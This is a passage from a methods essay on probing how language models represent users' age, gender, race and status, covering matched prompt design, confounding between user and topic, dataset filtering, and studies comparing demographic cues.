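The usual solution is to read the activations at a final phrase that all versions share. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues inserted Chen and colleagues' unfinished sentence about the user's age to take a measurement, and left it out of the rest of the conversation. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the last five tokens before the reply, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, because their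 prompts varied in length and only those five tokens were always the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) follows each question with "Yes" and with "No" and reads the activations at that answer.

When both versions of a conversation end with the same phrase, the researcher can subtract activations taken at the same final token. The rewritten words still affect those activations through attention, so the result can reflect differences in style as well as the user's age.

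The phrase can also influence the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the preceding conversation. Markers at the start of a turn are less likely to influence it because they mention no attribute, but a model may not have estimated the user's age at a point where it does not need to.

### Who writes the assistant's replies?

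A conversation with more than one turn also contains the assistant's replies. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 70-year-old ask the same question about a car loan. The reply to the 19-year-old recommends building up a credit history, while the reply to the 70-year-old mentions that retirement income is fixed. By the next question, each conversation contains two cues to the user's age: the user's statement and the assistant's reply. A probe could then predict the user's age by detecting "retirement income", even if the activations did not encode the stated age.

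We can separate the two effects by exchanging the replies. Let r₁ be the model's reply to user u₁ and r₀ its reply to user u₀. The activations at the next question then differ by

> h(u₁, r₁) − h(u₀, r₀) =
>
> [h(u₁, r₀) − h(u₀, r₀)]  (change of user, same reply)
>
> + [h(u₁, r₁) − h(u₁, r₀)]  (change of reply, same user)

Separating the effect of the user from the effect of the assistant's earlier reply requires a third conversation, in which the 70-year-old receives the reply written for the 19-year-old. This conversation is easy to make by copying the text, but few datasets include one, so their differences between users in later turns usually combine both effects.

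The model's earlier replies seem to matter. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues measured features of users' messages and models' replies separately and used them to predict the advice that followed. Neither set of features was consistently more important. Longer earlier replies correlated with more liberal answers to political questions, and more readable replies correlated with more conservative ones. Because users also influence reply length in natural conversations, these correlations do not show that length itself changes the answers.

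Generated replies are the right choice for studying ordinary use, where a model's early inference about a user can shape its reply, and that reply can then reinforce the inference when the model processes it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, each tested model writes its own replies of up to 100 tokens. But by the end of six rounds, a probe's output reflects the model's replies as well as the user's words.

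Using the same assistant replies in every version prevents them from becoming a second cue about the user. A researcher can generate each reply once, from a version of the conversation without any user cue, and paste it into all the others. If the user cue is a single line at the start, every token after that line then matches across versions, however many turns follow. The conversation becomes less natural, because a user may ask for advice suited to a 70-year-old and get an answer that ignores her age. The tested model may also treat that answer as a sign that her age does not matter.

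*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gives a model a recorded conversation and instructs it to reproduce the assistant's side with light paraphrasing. If the simulated user departs from the record, the model may use its own knowledge as long as it stays consistent with the record. This keeps the dialogue coherent, but being allowed to paraphrase also means the model can adjust its tone to the user.

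A single-turn design avoids the problem because it has no replies, but it cannot show whether information about the user lasts. This matters if directions can shift as a dialogue continues, as they can according to the title of *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. A direction that separates users by age in an opening message may fail six turns later.

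### A dataset of sixty messages

A small single-turn dataset with a line in front shows how the parts fit together. It has three users, four topics and five phrasings, which makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 messages. The users differ only in their first sentence:

> "I am 19 years old."
>
> "I am 45 years old."
>
> "I am 70 years old."

The topics are a car loan, a pension, tomato plants and candle wax on a tablecloth. Each topic has five versions of its request, and all three users send all of them. Two of the topics look like this:

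| Phrasing | Car loan | Tomato plants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car? | Should I water my tomato plants every day? |
| Courteous | Could you please tell me whether to take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car? | Could you please tell me whether to water my tomato plants every day? |
| Terse | Fixed-rate loan for a used car, yes or no? | Watering tomato plants every day, yes or no? |
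| Chatty | So I'm thinking of a fixed-rate loan for a used car. Good idea? | So I'm thinking of watering my tomato plants every day. Good idea? |
| Hesitant | I'm not sure a fixed-rate loan is the right way to buy a used car. | I'm not sure daily watering is right for tomato plants. |

One complete message reads:

> "I am 70 years old. Fixed-rate loan for a used car, yes or no?"

Each of the 20 requests gives three pairs of users (19 and 45, 19 and 70, 45 and 70), so the dataset contains 60 pairs that differ only in age. Within each pair, we can subtract the model's activations at every token of the request. Averaging the 20 differences between the 70-year-old and the 19-year-old gives a direction for age that doesn't depend on any single topic or phrasing. The same messages also contain 90 pairs that differ only in topic and 120 that differ only in phrasing. The tokens in those pairs don't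 line up, so we have to compare them at the markers that follow the message.

"Should I take my pension as a lump sum?" is a bizarre question from a 19-year-old, though it is sensible from a 70-year-old. If the model responds to that mismatch, its response becomes part of the age difference for pensions. All three users could plausibly ask on behalf of a neighbour, but that would add a second person with her own age to the conversation. The average difference also still includes any difference between the numerals 19 and 70 themselves. Sixty messages are enough for a demonstration but far too few to train a reliable probe on activations with thousands of dimensions.

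### SynthSys

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published a much larger dataset, SynthSys, in November 2025. It also puts the cue before the request, but in a *system prompt*, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. They started with 80 categories of user attribute, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, they generated system prompts that reveal it directly or indirectly. For each category, they generated user prompts that the model can answer only if it knows the attribute.

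One category is how often the user exercises. For the value "monthly", a system prompt tells the model that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. Each question belongs to the whole category rather than to one value, so the same question can follow system prompts for people who exercise daily or never. The topic therefore stays fixed within a category but changes between categories, since a question about calories suits a user's exercise habits but not their marital status.

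Choi and colleagues put the cue in the system prompt but took activations only from the user prompt. A decoder given the system prompt's activations could recover its words, so they used activations from the calorie question to measure what the model had carried forward. But because these questions were written so that answering them requires the attribute, the dataset does not show whether a model also carries it forward when it is irrelevant, as it would be for the candle wax.

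They then filtered the dataset by *revealed belief*, the user attribute that a model's answers to follow-up questions show it to be assuming. If a model recommends a dress to someone who asks what to wear to a wedding, its answer reveals an assumption that the user is a woman. For every pair of prompts, the tested model wrote two answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged which value each answer assumed, with the options in up to ten different orders and "none of the above" among them. Averaging the judge's probabilities gave a score p(a) for each value *a*. A pair stayed in the dataset if the intended value had the highest score and also passed a second test:

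> p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01

The baseline score comes from two answers to the same question with an empty system prompt. Without this baseline, a model that answers every user as if they were American would appear to use the system prompt whenever it described an American.

| Tested model | Pairs before filtering | Pairs after filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 399,232 | 78,964 | 20% |
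| Llama 3.1 70B | 421,632 | 109,514 | 26% |

Choi and colleagues needed the filter because they were training decoders to identify what a model assumes about its user. A pair in which the model ignores the system prompt would train the decoder on a false answer. Without the filter, their decoders were generally as good or worse at identifying attributes, and almost as good at changing the model's behaviour.

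### Keeping only the cases that worked

A filtered dataset can't be used to measure how often a model uses information about its user, because the filter removes every pair in which the model visibly failed to use it. The share of pairs kept is a better guide. Llama 3.1 8B passed the test on about a fifth of the pairs, although the system prompt gave it the attribute each time. That share understates how often the model uses the information because, according to Choi and colleagues, the filter also removes badly made examples.

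The same selection should make a probe do better on the surviving pairs than it would on all of them, because a model's answers are more likely to reflect an attribute when its activations encode the attribute strongly. The selection also makes models difficult to compare, because the 8B and 70B versions of SynthSys contain different pairs.

Some pairs may pass by chance. A model that ignores the system prompt might, when asked what to wear to a wedding, recommend a dress half the time and a suit the other half. Both answers then recommend a dress with probability 1/4, and the baseline answers are not both dresses with probability 3/4. If the label is "female" and the judge makes no mistakes, the pair passes 3/16 of the time, about 19%, though the model never used the label. The real rate should be much lower, because every attribute in SynthSys has at least three values and many answers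 reflect no assumption about the user. Generating new answers for the pairs that passed would show how many had passed by chance.

Filtering can also undo the matching. Suppose we filter the sixty messages, and the model's answers reveal an assumed age only when the 19-year-old asks about the car loan or the 70-year-old asks about the pension. In the ten messages that remain, every 19-year-old asks about cars and every 70-year-old asks about pensions, so a probe can identify the user's age every time by detecting the word "pension".

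Keeping or dropping each request for all three users together would preserve the balance between age and topic, but the dataset would still favour requests where age visibly affects the answer. Choi and colleagues also released the unfiltered prompts, so others can train a probe on the filtered pairs and test it on the full set.

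## How does crossing users with topics separate their effects?

In the sixty-message dataset, every user sends every request. To measure how much the user and the topic each contribute, we can write the activation for a message from user *u* about topic *t* as a sum:

> h(u, t) = μ + a(u) + b(t) + c(u, t) + ε

Here μ is the average activation over the whole grid. The *user effect* a(u) is the average for one user minus μ, and the *topic effect* b(t) is the average for one topic minus μ. The *interaction* c(u, t) is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting the first three terms, and it differs from zero when the user's effect depends on the topic. The last term, ε, is noise, the difference between a single message's activation and its cell's average.

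A model that reads the same text twice computes the same activations, so the noise here comes from the choice of phrasing. With only one message per cell, we can't tell this noise from an interaction between user and topic.

### Four numbers on one direction

All the terms in the sum are vectors. To turn them into single numbers, we project each activation onto a direction, which means taking its dot product with a vector of length 1. Suppose a researcher does this with a supposed gender direction and gets these invented averages:

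| User | Gardening | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Man | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With two users, the user effect is easiest to report as the difference between their averages, 2.3 − 0.7 = 1.6. The topic effect is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The woman scores 2.0 higher than the man on gardening but only 1.2 higher on cars, so there is also an interaction. In the notation above, the woman's message about gardening scores 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.0, where 0.2 is the interaction.

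Suppose the dataset contains only women asking about gardening and men asking about cars. The researcher would subtract 0.4 from 3.0 and report a "gender" difference of 2.6, which is the user effect of 1.6 plus the topic effect of 1.0. If the women asked about cars and the men about gardening, the difference would be 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. The model is the same in both cases, but gender looks more than four times as important in the first dataset.

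Real datasets are rarely so extreme. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men ask about gardening, the women average 2.72 and the men 0.52. The difference of 2.2 is still 0.6 more than the user effect.

Averaging over topics can hide an interaction. If the woman scored 2 higher than the man on gardening and 2 lower on cars, the average user effect would be zero even though her gender changed the activations for both topics. Projecting the activations onto the chosen direction can also hide an interaction, because it removes differences along other directions. Comparing the full difference vectors between the two users for each topic can reveal it. Without an interaction, these vectors are identical, and the averages of the four cells form a parallelogram.

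This kind of sum comes from analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in measurements among several factors. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) applies a similar sum to activations, with a token's position and its context as the two factors. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the task and the current token instead, and reports a *residual variance ratio*, the share of activation variance that these two factors don't explain. The ratio is low late in a context.

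A low ratio doesn't show that the effects are additive, because each cell's average already includes the interaction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tests additivity separately. In the gardening example, the user accounts for 69% of the variance between cells, the topic for 27% and the interaction for 4%.

Researchers can cross more than two factors. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) crosses two models, three demographic profiles, two ways of signalling the profile and four topics, which makes 48 cells and over 24,000 responses. It compares the models' responses, but the same grid would work for comparing activations. Its topics are gender, race, religion and politics, so a user's stated race could easily matter more for one topic than for another. With around 500 responses per cell, the design could detect such a difference.

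### The effect of a cue and the effect of an identity

The 1.6 in the example is a *direct effect*, the change that results from changing the cue while keeping the topic the same. The *total effect* also includes any influence that identity has through what people ask about. If women ask about gardening more often than men do, some of the difference between women's and men's conversations comes from gender's effect on the topic, which in turn affects the model.

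With the 80% and 20% shares above, the total effect is 2.2, and the interaction allows several equally valid ways to divide it between the cue and the topic. If both groups asked about gardening as often as the men do, the cue's effect would be 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.36, leaving 0.84 for the topic. At the women's rate, the cue's effect would be 1.84, leaving 0.36. The division that seems natural, 1.6 for the cue and 0.6 for the topic, comes from a crossed dataset with equal numbers in each cell, where each topic is equally common.

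Finding a user representation requires the direct effect, because the total effect also includes the representation of the topic, such as gardening. The total effect is the right measure of whether women get worse advice than men, because it makes little difference to a woman who gets bad advice whether the model responded to her gender or to her choice of topic.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found an example of this in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, their study of conversations with real users. Younger users were more likely to discuss job searches, and the models recommended lower salaries after such conversations, so younger users received slightly lower recommendations on average. A dataset that gives every age group the same topics would remove this disadvantage, so a researcher using it to check for unfair salary advice would miss it.

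They also compared the influence of group and topic directly. For pairs of users from PRISM, they calculated how far apart the model's answers were when the two users shared a demographic group, a topic, both or neither. Gemma 3 12B's salary recommendations differed on average by:

| Pair of users | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

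Changing the topic adds $194 or $173 to the average difference, while changing the group adds $25 or $4. The topic matters more than the group, but neither explains most of the variation, since two users with the same group and topic still get recommendations almost $1,500 apart. The topics are also broad, coming from 22 clusters of opening messages that cover 70% of the conversations. Two users on the same topic may therefore be discussing quite different things, which could account for some of the $25.

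In the same study, adding the topic to a regression that already contained the users' attributes reduced the influence of those attributes by a median of 15%. I would treat this as only a rough guide to how much of the total effect passes through the topic, because the regression is designed to shrink its coefficients and divides the credit between predictors that overlap.

### Which messages to hold out

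A balanced grid prevents a probe from using the topic to predict the user, but the probe may still learn patterns that work only for the topics in the grid. For example, it might learn one pattern that separates ages in messages about pensions and another for messages about car loans. Testing it on new messages about the same topics would not reveal this, so the test needs a topic that was absent from training. With the 60 messages, a researcher would train on the 45 about three of the topics, test on the 15 about the fourth, and repeat until each topic had been the test topic once.

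The probes in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) predict how strongly Gemma 3 27B prefers one task to another, which is a property of the model, not the user. After training each probe, the researchers removed its direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The later probes did almost as well as the first on held-out tasks from the same mixture of topics, but far worse on a topic left out of training. The paper concludes that the later directions encode confounds specific to particular topics. Testing only on a random split would have made all of the directions look like good preference directions.

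The same reasoning applies to templates. If a probe trains on all five phrasings of the car loan request, good results on those phrasings are weak evidence that it will work on a sixth. *Readable, Faithful, Used* treats disagreement between its four templates as a sign that a result is fragile. The strictest test uses a topic and a phrasing that are both new to the probe.

Both messages in a matched pair also need to be on the same side of the train-test split. Suppose the 70-year-old's plain request about a car loan is in the test set and the 19-year-old's is in the training set. The two texts are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a classifier that relied on the most similar training example would get the test message wrong. Splitting pairs can therefore push accuracy below chance, whereas splitting near-duplicates with the same label inflates it.

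### Resampling whole pairs

Pairs also affect how we calculate uncertainty. The 60 messages contain 20 requests, and each request gives one difference between the 70-year-old and the 19-year-old. A *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of an average by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the average. Here each draw should select a request and include all three users' versions of it. Drawing messages individually would break up the pairs and mix differences between requests into the comparison between users.

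Suppose the projections of the 20 requests have a standard deviation of 1 for each user, and the two users' projections have a correlation of 0.9. If we treat the messages as independent, the standard error of the difference between the users' means is √(2/20), or about 0.32. If we keep the pairs together, it is √(2 × 0.1/20), or 0.10. Ignoring the pairs could therefore miss an effect that is clear in the paired analysis.

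The opposite mistake is to treat many phrasings as if they were many topics. In the gardening example, a researcher could write 1,000 phrasings per cell and estimate the two user differences, 2.0 and 1.2, almost exactly. Their average, 1.6, would be very precise for gardening and cars. But the dataset would still contain only two topics, whose user differences are 0.8 apart, and the researcher couldn't tell from these what the difference would be for cookery. To generalise to other topics, researchers need to resample whole topics, with all their pairs, and they need far more than two.

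### Fourteen thousand simulated conversations

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues partly cross stated identities with stereotyped subject matter. Their users belong to 13 groups:

- Age: child, teenager, adult, older adult
- Gender: female, male, non-binary
- Race: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White
- Socioeconomic status: high, low

They collected 404 items that people associate with these groups, such as miso soup, beer and going to the mall. Most came from 141 social science articles, which reported either a stereotype about the group or an actual preference of its members. The character traits came from an existing benchmark for bias. More than half of the items are hobbies. They found no suitable items for non-binary people, so only the other 12 groups have their own items, around 33 each. Another six items, including bread and water, are neutral.

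For each of the six rounds after the introduction, a program picks food, drinks, hobbies or character traits at random, then a template and an item. There are four types of conversation, with 250 conversations for each combination of groups:

| Type | User's introduction | Items | Combinations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown+neutral | Plain greeting | Neutral | 1 | 250 |
| unknown+stereotype | Plain greeting | Associated with one group | 12 | 3,000 |
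| explicit+neutral | States a group | Neutral | 13 | 3,250 |
| explicit+stereotype-clash | States a group | Associated with a different group | 30 | 7,500 |

The models are Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small and several generations old. Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to measure what each model encoded about the user after the introduction and again after one, three and six rounds. They trained the probes only on introductions and averaged the results over the last five layers.

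They also measured *surprisal*, which is higher the less probable a model considers a word. After the inserted words "I think the age of this user is", they calculated

> surprisal(g) = −log p(g | conversation)

for each group *g*, and recorded which group had the lowest value. Unlike the probe, this measure needs no training, but it has no "no information" option, so one group always comes out ahead. Finally, they asked the models direct questions ("What is my age?") and indirect ones ("How much sleep should I get at my age?"), and searched the answers for explicit mentions of a group.

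### Do the models retain what users say about themselves?

The later rounds test the probes better than the introductions, which state the answer. If a user who has said that she is 16 goes on to discuss bread and films, a probe can identify her age group only if information about it survives in the activations. After six rounds of neutral items, the two measures picked out the stated group in the following percentages of conversations:

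| Attribute | Gemma (probe / surprisal) | Llama (probe / surprisal) | OLMo (probe / surprisal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 86.6 / 89.1 | 99.4 / 91.8 | 66.6 / 87.2 |
| Gender | 94.4 / 69.3 | 94.3 / 77.2 | 44.1 / 90.4 |
| Race | 99.8 / 91.6 | 91.0 / 98.8 | 74.5 / 72.1 |
| Socioeconomic status | 99.8 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 99.8 | 92.2 / 100.0 |

Llama and Gemma retain most of what users say about themselves. OLMo's results depend on the measure. Its gender probe is right only 44% of the time, but the stated gender still has the lowest surprisal in 90% of conversations. The model must therefore still have the information, and the probe, which was trained on opening messages, no longer detects it.

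By the end, Gemma never named the user's socioeconomic status when asked directly, although the probe could still detect it almost every time. Most of the failures were refusals or answers that mentioned no group. When asked indirectly about age, Gemma named only the correct group in about 38% of answers, no group in 56%, and only a wrong group in 0.4%. Relying on answers alone would therefore have greatly understated how much information about the user Gemma retained.

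### When only the items suggest a group

In the next comparison, the user never states an identity, and the items are either neutral or associated with one group. The table shows how often the probe predicted that group after six rounds, first with neutral items and then with the group's own items, as rounded percentages:

| Group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 100 → 100 | 90 → 95 | 1 → 36 |
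| Teenager | 0 → 42 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 1 |
| Adult | 0 → 11 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 9 |
| Older adult | 0 → 21 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |
| Female | 36 → 93 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Male | 61 → 72 | 0 → 11 | 2 → 11 |
| Asian | 7 → 99 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 0 |
| Black | 28 → 87 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 0 |
| Hispanic | 0 → 89 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 5 |
| White | 8 → 26 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| High status | 19 → 66 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Low status | 77 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

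Stereotyped items have a large effect in Gemma, a smaller one in Llama and a very small one in OLMo. Items associated with Hispanic and Asian people have the largest effects on Gemma's and Llama's race probes, while items associated with White people have the smallest. The White-associated items may have less effect because they are less distinctive and resemble the neutral ones.

Gemma's neutral results are a problem because its probe should output "no information" after six rounds about things like bread and water, but it classifies every user as a child and assigns a male or female gender in 96% of conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues were surprised by the default to "child", which also appears in Llama, and noted that Gemma's other predictions became more random as the conversation went on. Gemma may be inferring these attributes from very little evidence, or its probe may work badly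 outside the introductions it was trained on. The rise from 7% to 99% for Asian users is too large to dismiss as drift, but the rise from 61% to 72% for men is hard to interpret because the starting point is already wrong.

Surprisal has its own defaults. With neutral items and no stated race, "Black" had the lowest surprisal in 98% of Gemma's conversations, and "White" did in nearly all of Llama's. They may partly reflect how common each word is in such sentences. Changes from the neutral baseline are more useful than the raw percentages, and some of them contradict the probes. OLMo's probe never predicted "female", with or without the associated items, but "female" had the lowest surprisal in 16% of conversations without those items and 74% with them.

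The items also affected some of the models' answers. The models almost never named the associated group when answering direct questions. But after conversations with Hispanic-associated items, 34% of Llama's answers to indirect questions mentioned that group, compared with none after neutral conversations. For Asian-associated items, the share rose from 2% to 26%.

None of this shows that the models were wrong about their users, because these simulated users had no identity to get wrong.

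### When the items contradict the user

In the clash conversations, a user might say he is a man and then ask about hobbies associated with women. The first number in each cell below is how often the probe predicted the stated gender after six rounds with neutral items, and the second is how often it did so with contradictory items. The number in brackets is how often it predicted the gender associated with the contradictory items.

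| Stated gender | Items | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | 99 → 69 (29) | 91 → 55 (39) | 9 → 2 (6) |
| Male | Female | 100 → 56 (41) | 93 → 61 (29) | 81 → 42 (0) |
| Non-binary | Female | 85 → 37 (60) | 99 → 89 (1) | 42 → 31 (0) |
| Non-binary | Male | 85 → 27 (56) | 99 → 77 (20) | 42 → 19 (13) |

A topic can weaken a model's representation of a user's stated gender without replacing it with another gender. When men discuss female-associated items, OLMo's probe identifies them as male half as often as before but never labels them female. In Gemma and Llama, however, much of the drop in accuracy comes from the probes labelling users with the gender associated with the items. The items also affect Gemma's answers. When a non-binary user discusses male-associated items, 23% of Gemma's answers to indirect questions mention the male group, up from 3% with neutral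 items.

For race, only Gemma's probe shows large effects across most combinations. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe still predicted the stated race after six rounds. It almost always did with neutral items.

| Stated race | Asian items | Black items | Hispanic items | White items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | – | 46.5 | 28.2 | 98.6 |
| Black | 34.1 | – | 23.9 | 97.0 |
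| Hispanic | 38.1 | 57.8 | – | 89.8 |
| White | 32.0 | 39.3 | 36.1 | – |

The last column helps rule out another explanation for the drop in accuracy. Stereotyped conversations also draw on a wider range of items than neutral ones, and they include character traits, which have no neutral versions. If these differences caused the drop, White-associated items should lower accuracy too, but they barely do.

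Llama mostly retained users' stated race. The main exception was White users, whose race the probe detected in only 65% of neutral conversations and 43% to 62% of clash conversations.

For age, contradictory items sometimes made the probe more accurate. Gemma's probe correctly classified stated teenagers in 76% of neutral conversations and 97% of conversations with items associated with older adults. It labelled the other 24% in neutral conversations as children, and the older adults' items apparently countered that tendency. The six "neutral" items are therefore a poor baseline for age.

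### How far is the design crossed?

The empty diagonal in the race table is the main gap in the design. No user states an identity and then discusses items associated with that group, so there are no women discussing female-associated hobbies and no Asian users discussing Asian-associated food. In the gardening example, the clash conversations include the woman discussing cars and the man discussing gardening, but not the woman discussing gardening or the man discussing cars.

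The neutral conversations fill some of this gap. They show the effect of a stated identity when the items are neutral, and comparing them with the clash conversations shows the effect of the items when the identity is fixed. We can also estimate one kind of interaction, which is how the effect of the items depends on the stated identity. In Gemma, female-associated items raise the share of "female" predictions by 57 percentage points for users who have stated no gender, by 41 for those who said they were men and by 51 for those who said they were non-binary. In Llama, the figures are 20, 27 and 1, so stating a non-binary identity almost completely blocks the effect, but stating a male identity doesn't reduce it.

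These interactions appear in the probe's predictions, and the activations may behave differently. A prediction changes only when one class overtakes another, so equal shifts in the activations can produce very different percentages. The matching conversations would also show whether a stated identity and items consistent with it reinforce each other, or the items add nothing once the user has stated their identity.

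"Topic" also has a narrow meaning here, since replacing "bread" with "miso soup" only changes an item within the same request for food recommendations. Moving from gardening to cars would change what the user wants to know. The collection has only 23 drinks, about two per group, so if the program picks each subject equally often, a quarter of the rounds rely on very few words. Six items in a row associated with the same group also give a stronger signal than most real conversations do, which may help explain why the same researchers later found much weaker inference from real users' conversations.

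The identity cues also overlap. The descriptions of children and of female users both include "a girl", and some female users introduce themselves as "a grandmother", so the gender probe may learn something about age. The four non-binary descriptions all contain the word "non-binary", which makes that group easier to recognise from a single word.

The conversations aren't matched pairs either, because the items and their order are drawn separately for each one, and the models' replies then differ too. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested for significance by comparing counts of conversations. The 250 conversations were built from six neutral items, so the counts are less independent than the test assumes, but this matters little for a change as large as 7% to 99%.

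The introductions mention no food, so when miso soup moves the race probe towards "Asian", the activations must have moved towards those of users who said they were Asian. As with the 19-year-old who asks about a pension, the cause could be an inference about the user or the subject matter itself. A useful control would attribute the items to someone else, for example by having the user ask what to cook for a neighbour who loves miso soup. If the probe still predicted that the user was Asian, it would be responding to the subject matter. The steering experiment in the same paper can't distinguish between the two causes because it doesn't include this control.

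## Do different cues to the same identity give the same result?

The users in the clash conversations said who they were. More often, a chatbot's only cue is a name, a way of writing or an earlier conversation. Studies of how models treat different groups typically use one of these cues and report the result as the effect of race or gender, which assumes that another cue would have given the same result.

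Tonneau and colleagues tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They used names, past conversations and stated labels as cues to users' race and gender, and dialect as a cue to race only. In the prompts, users ask whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether something that happened to them is legal, or what starting salary to request. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered with yes, no or a number. The study measured these answers, not the models' activations. Nearly all the other evidence on this question also comes from models' answers, so the evidence bears only indirectly on user representations.

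### How far the answers shift together

For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues calculated a shift:

> shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

If a model says yes 70% of the time without a cue and 80% of the time with a Black-associated name, the shift is 0.10. They then correlated the shifts from different cues across thousands of prompts. A correlation of 1 means that two cues raise and lower the same answers in proportion. For cues to the same group, the averages were:

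| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Past conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The correlation between Black and White users under the same cue was 0.98, while the correlation for the same group under different kinds of cue was only 0.66. The cue therefore affected the answers more than the group did.

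This is less strange than it sounds, because a cue has a form as well as a meaning. Every name arrives in a line of stored memory before the question, and that line may change the answer whoever the name belongs to. We can write the shift for a prompt *x* as

> d(x) = f(x) + g(x)

where *f* is the effect of the cue's form, which is the same for both groups, and *g* is the effect of the group. If the two groups' *g* terms are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between their shifts equals the share of the variation that comes from *f*. A correlation of 0.98 would then attribute 98% of the variation to the form and 2% to the group. Likewise, the 0.99 between name lists may mostly show that a memory note has the same effect whichever list supplies the name. Subtracting the White shift from the Black shift for each prompt would cancel *f*, and correlating those differences would test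 more directly whether two cues agree about race.

The averages for different cues also rest on different numbers of answers. For each healthcare prompt, the two smaller models gave three answers to the dialect version and 300 to the versions with Black-associated names (100 names, three runs each). If a model says yes 70% of the time, an average of three answers has a standard error of 0.26, against 0.03 for an average of 300. The dialect shifts are therefore much noisier, which lowers their correlation with the shifts from other cues. The no-cue average also rests on three answers, and subtracting the same noisy average from every cue's average raises all the correlations. Noise may explain some of dialect's low correlation, but dialect is also the only cue that rewrites the request itself.

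Weeber and colleagues found much higher correlations, between 0.91 and 0.96, for six cues and seven models. The cues were names and stated attributes, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and past conversations written by either people or language models. Their result doesn't contradict the lower figures, because they correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts. A question about a serious symptom gets a yes under any cue, so differences between questions raise the correlation between cues. Every correlation was above 0.98 for salaries, which depend heavily on the job and the city. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for judging whether medical claims are true.

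### When the group difference changes sign

An audit for bias has to measure the difference between groups, which Tonneau and colleagues express as a ratio. A ratio of 1.05 for healthcare means that a model recommends a doctor 5% more often to Black users than to White users. The researchers counted a reversal wherever two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. They tested three models on three tasks, and eight of the nine combinations contained a reversal for race, while eight did for gender.

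Some of these reversals are substantial. GPT-5.2's ratios for legal advice range from 0.959, which disadvantages Black users, to 1.024, which favours them. But the definition of a reversal does not require either ratio to differ reliably from 1. Llama's legal advice counts as a reversal with ratios from 0.950 to 1.000, although one cue shows a 5% disadvantage and another shows practically none. The count is therefore stronger evidence that the cue affects the size of a measured bias than that it usually changes the direction.

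Tonneau and colleagues also measured how often a single cue led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues for the same model and task. For race, the possible conclusions were that the model favoured Black users, favoured White users or showed parity. Single cues disagreed with the majority 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That is somewhat too strong, because the disagreements include findings of parity where the majority found a difference.

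The majority depends on the choice of cues. Three of the seven or eight cues to race are lists of names. These lists produce almost identical shifts, so they usually count as three votes for the same result. This may help explain why names rarely departed from the majority, while dialect did so in six of nine combinations and past conversations in five.

Weeber and colleagues tested for significant differences between groups in 24 comparisons, covering eight tasks for each of three attributes (age, gender and race). They found differences in one comparison when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a conversation written by people, and in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute. The researchers suggest that a model treats users' statements about themselves as requests for a tailored answer, even when the statements are irrelevant to the question.

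Which comparisons showed a difference also depended on the cue. Human conversations produced a difference in nine comparisons, and another cue produced exactly the same pattern in only two of them. In 12 of the 15 comparisons where the conversations produced no difference, at least one other cue did. In one task, the model judges whether the writer of a Reddit post was at fault and is scored by its agreement with Reddit users. On this task, past conversations often gave lower accuracy for White users and higher for Black users, while stated labels gave the opposite.

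However, each group had only five conversations or five names, and the significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation. With over ten million answers, the study measures the effects of those particular conversations precisely, but another five might have given a different pattern. Weeber and colleagues did not control the topics of the conversations, so a significant difference could come from the topics.

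### How often a cue makes the model infer the group

One reason why cues might disagree is that some hardly register as signs of race. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often they inferred "Black" from prompts with a cue to a Black user, in percent:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
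| Stated label | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Names, range over three lists | 4.7–11.2 | 8.6–35.6 | 0.0 |
| Past conversations, range over two datasets | 0.1–1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

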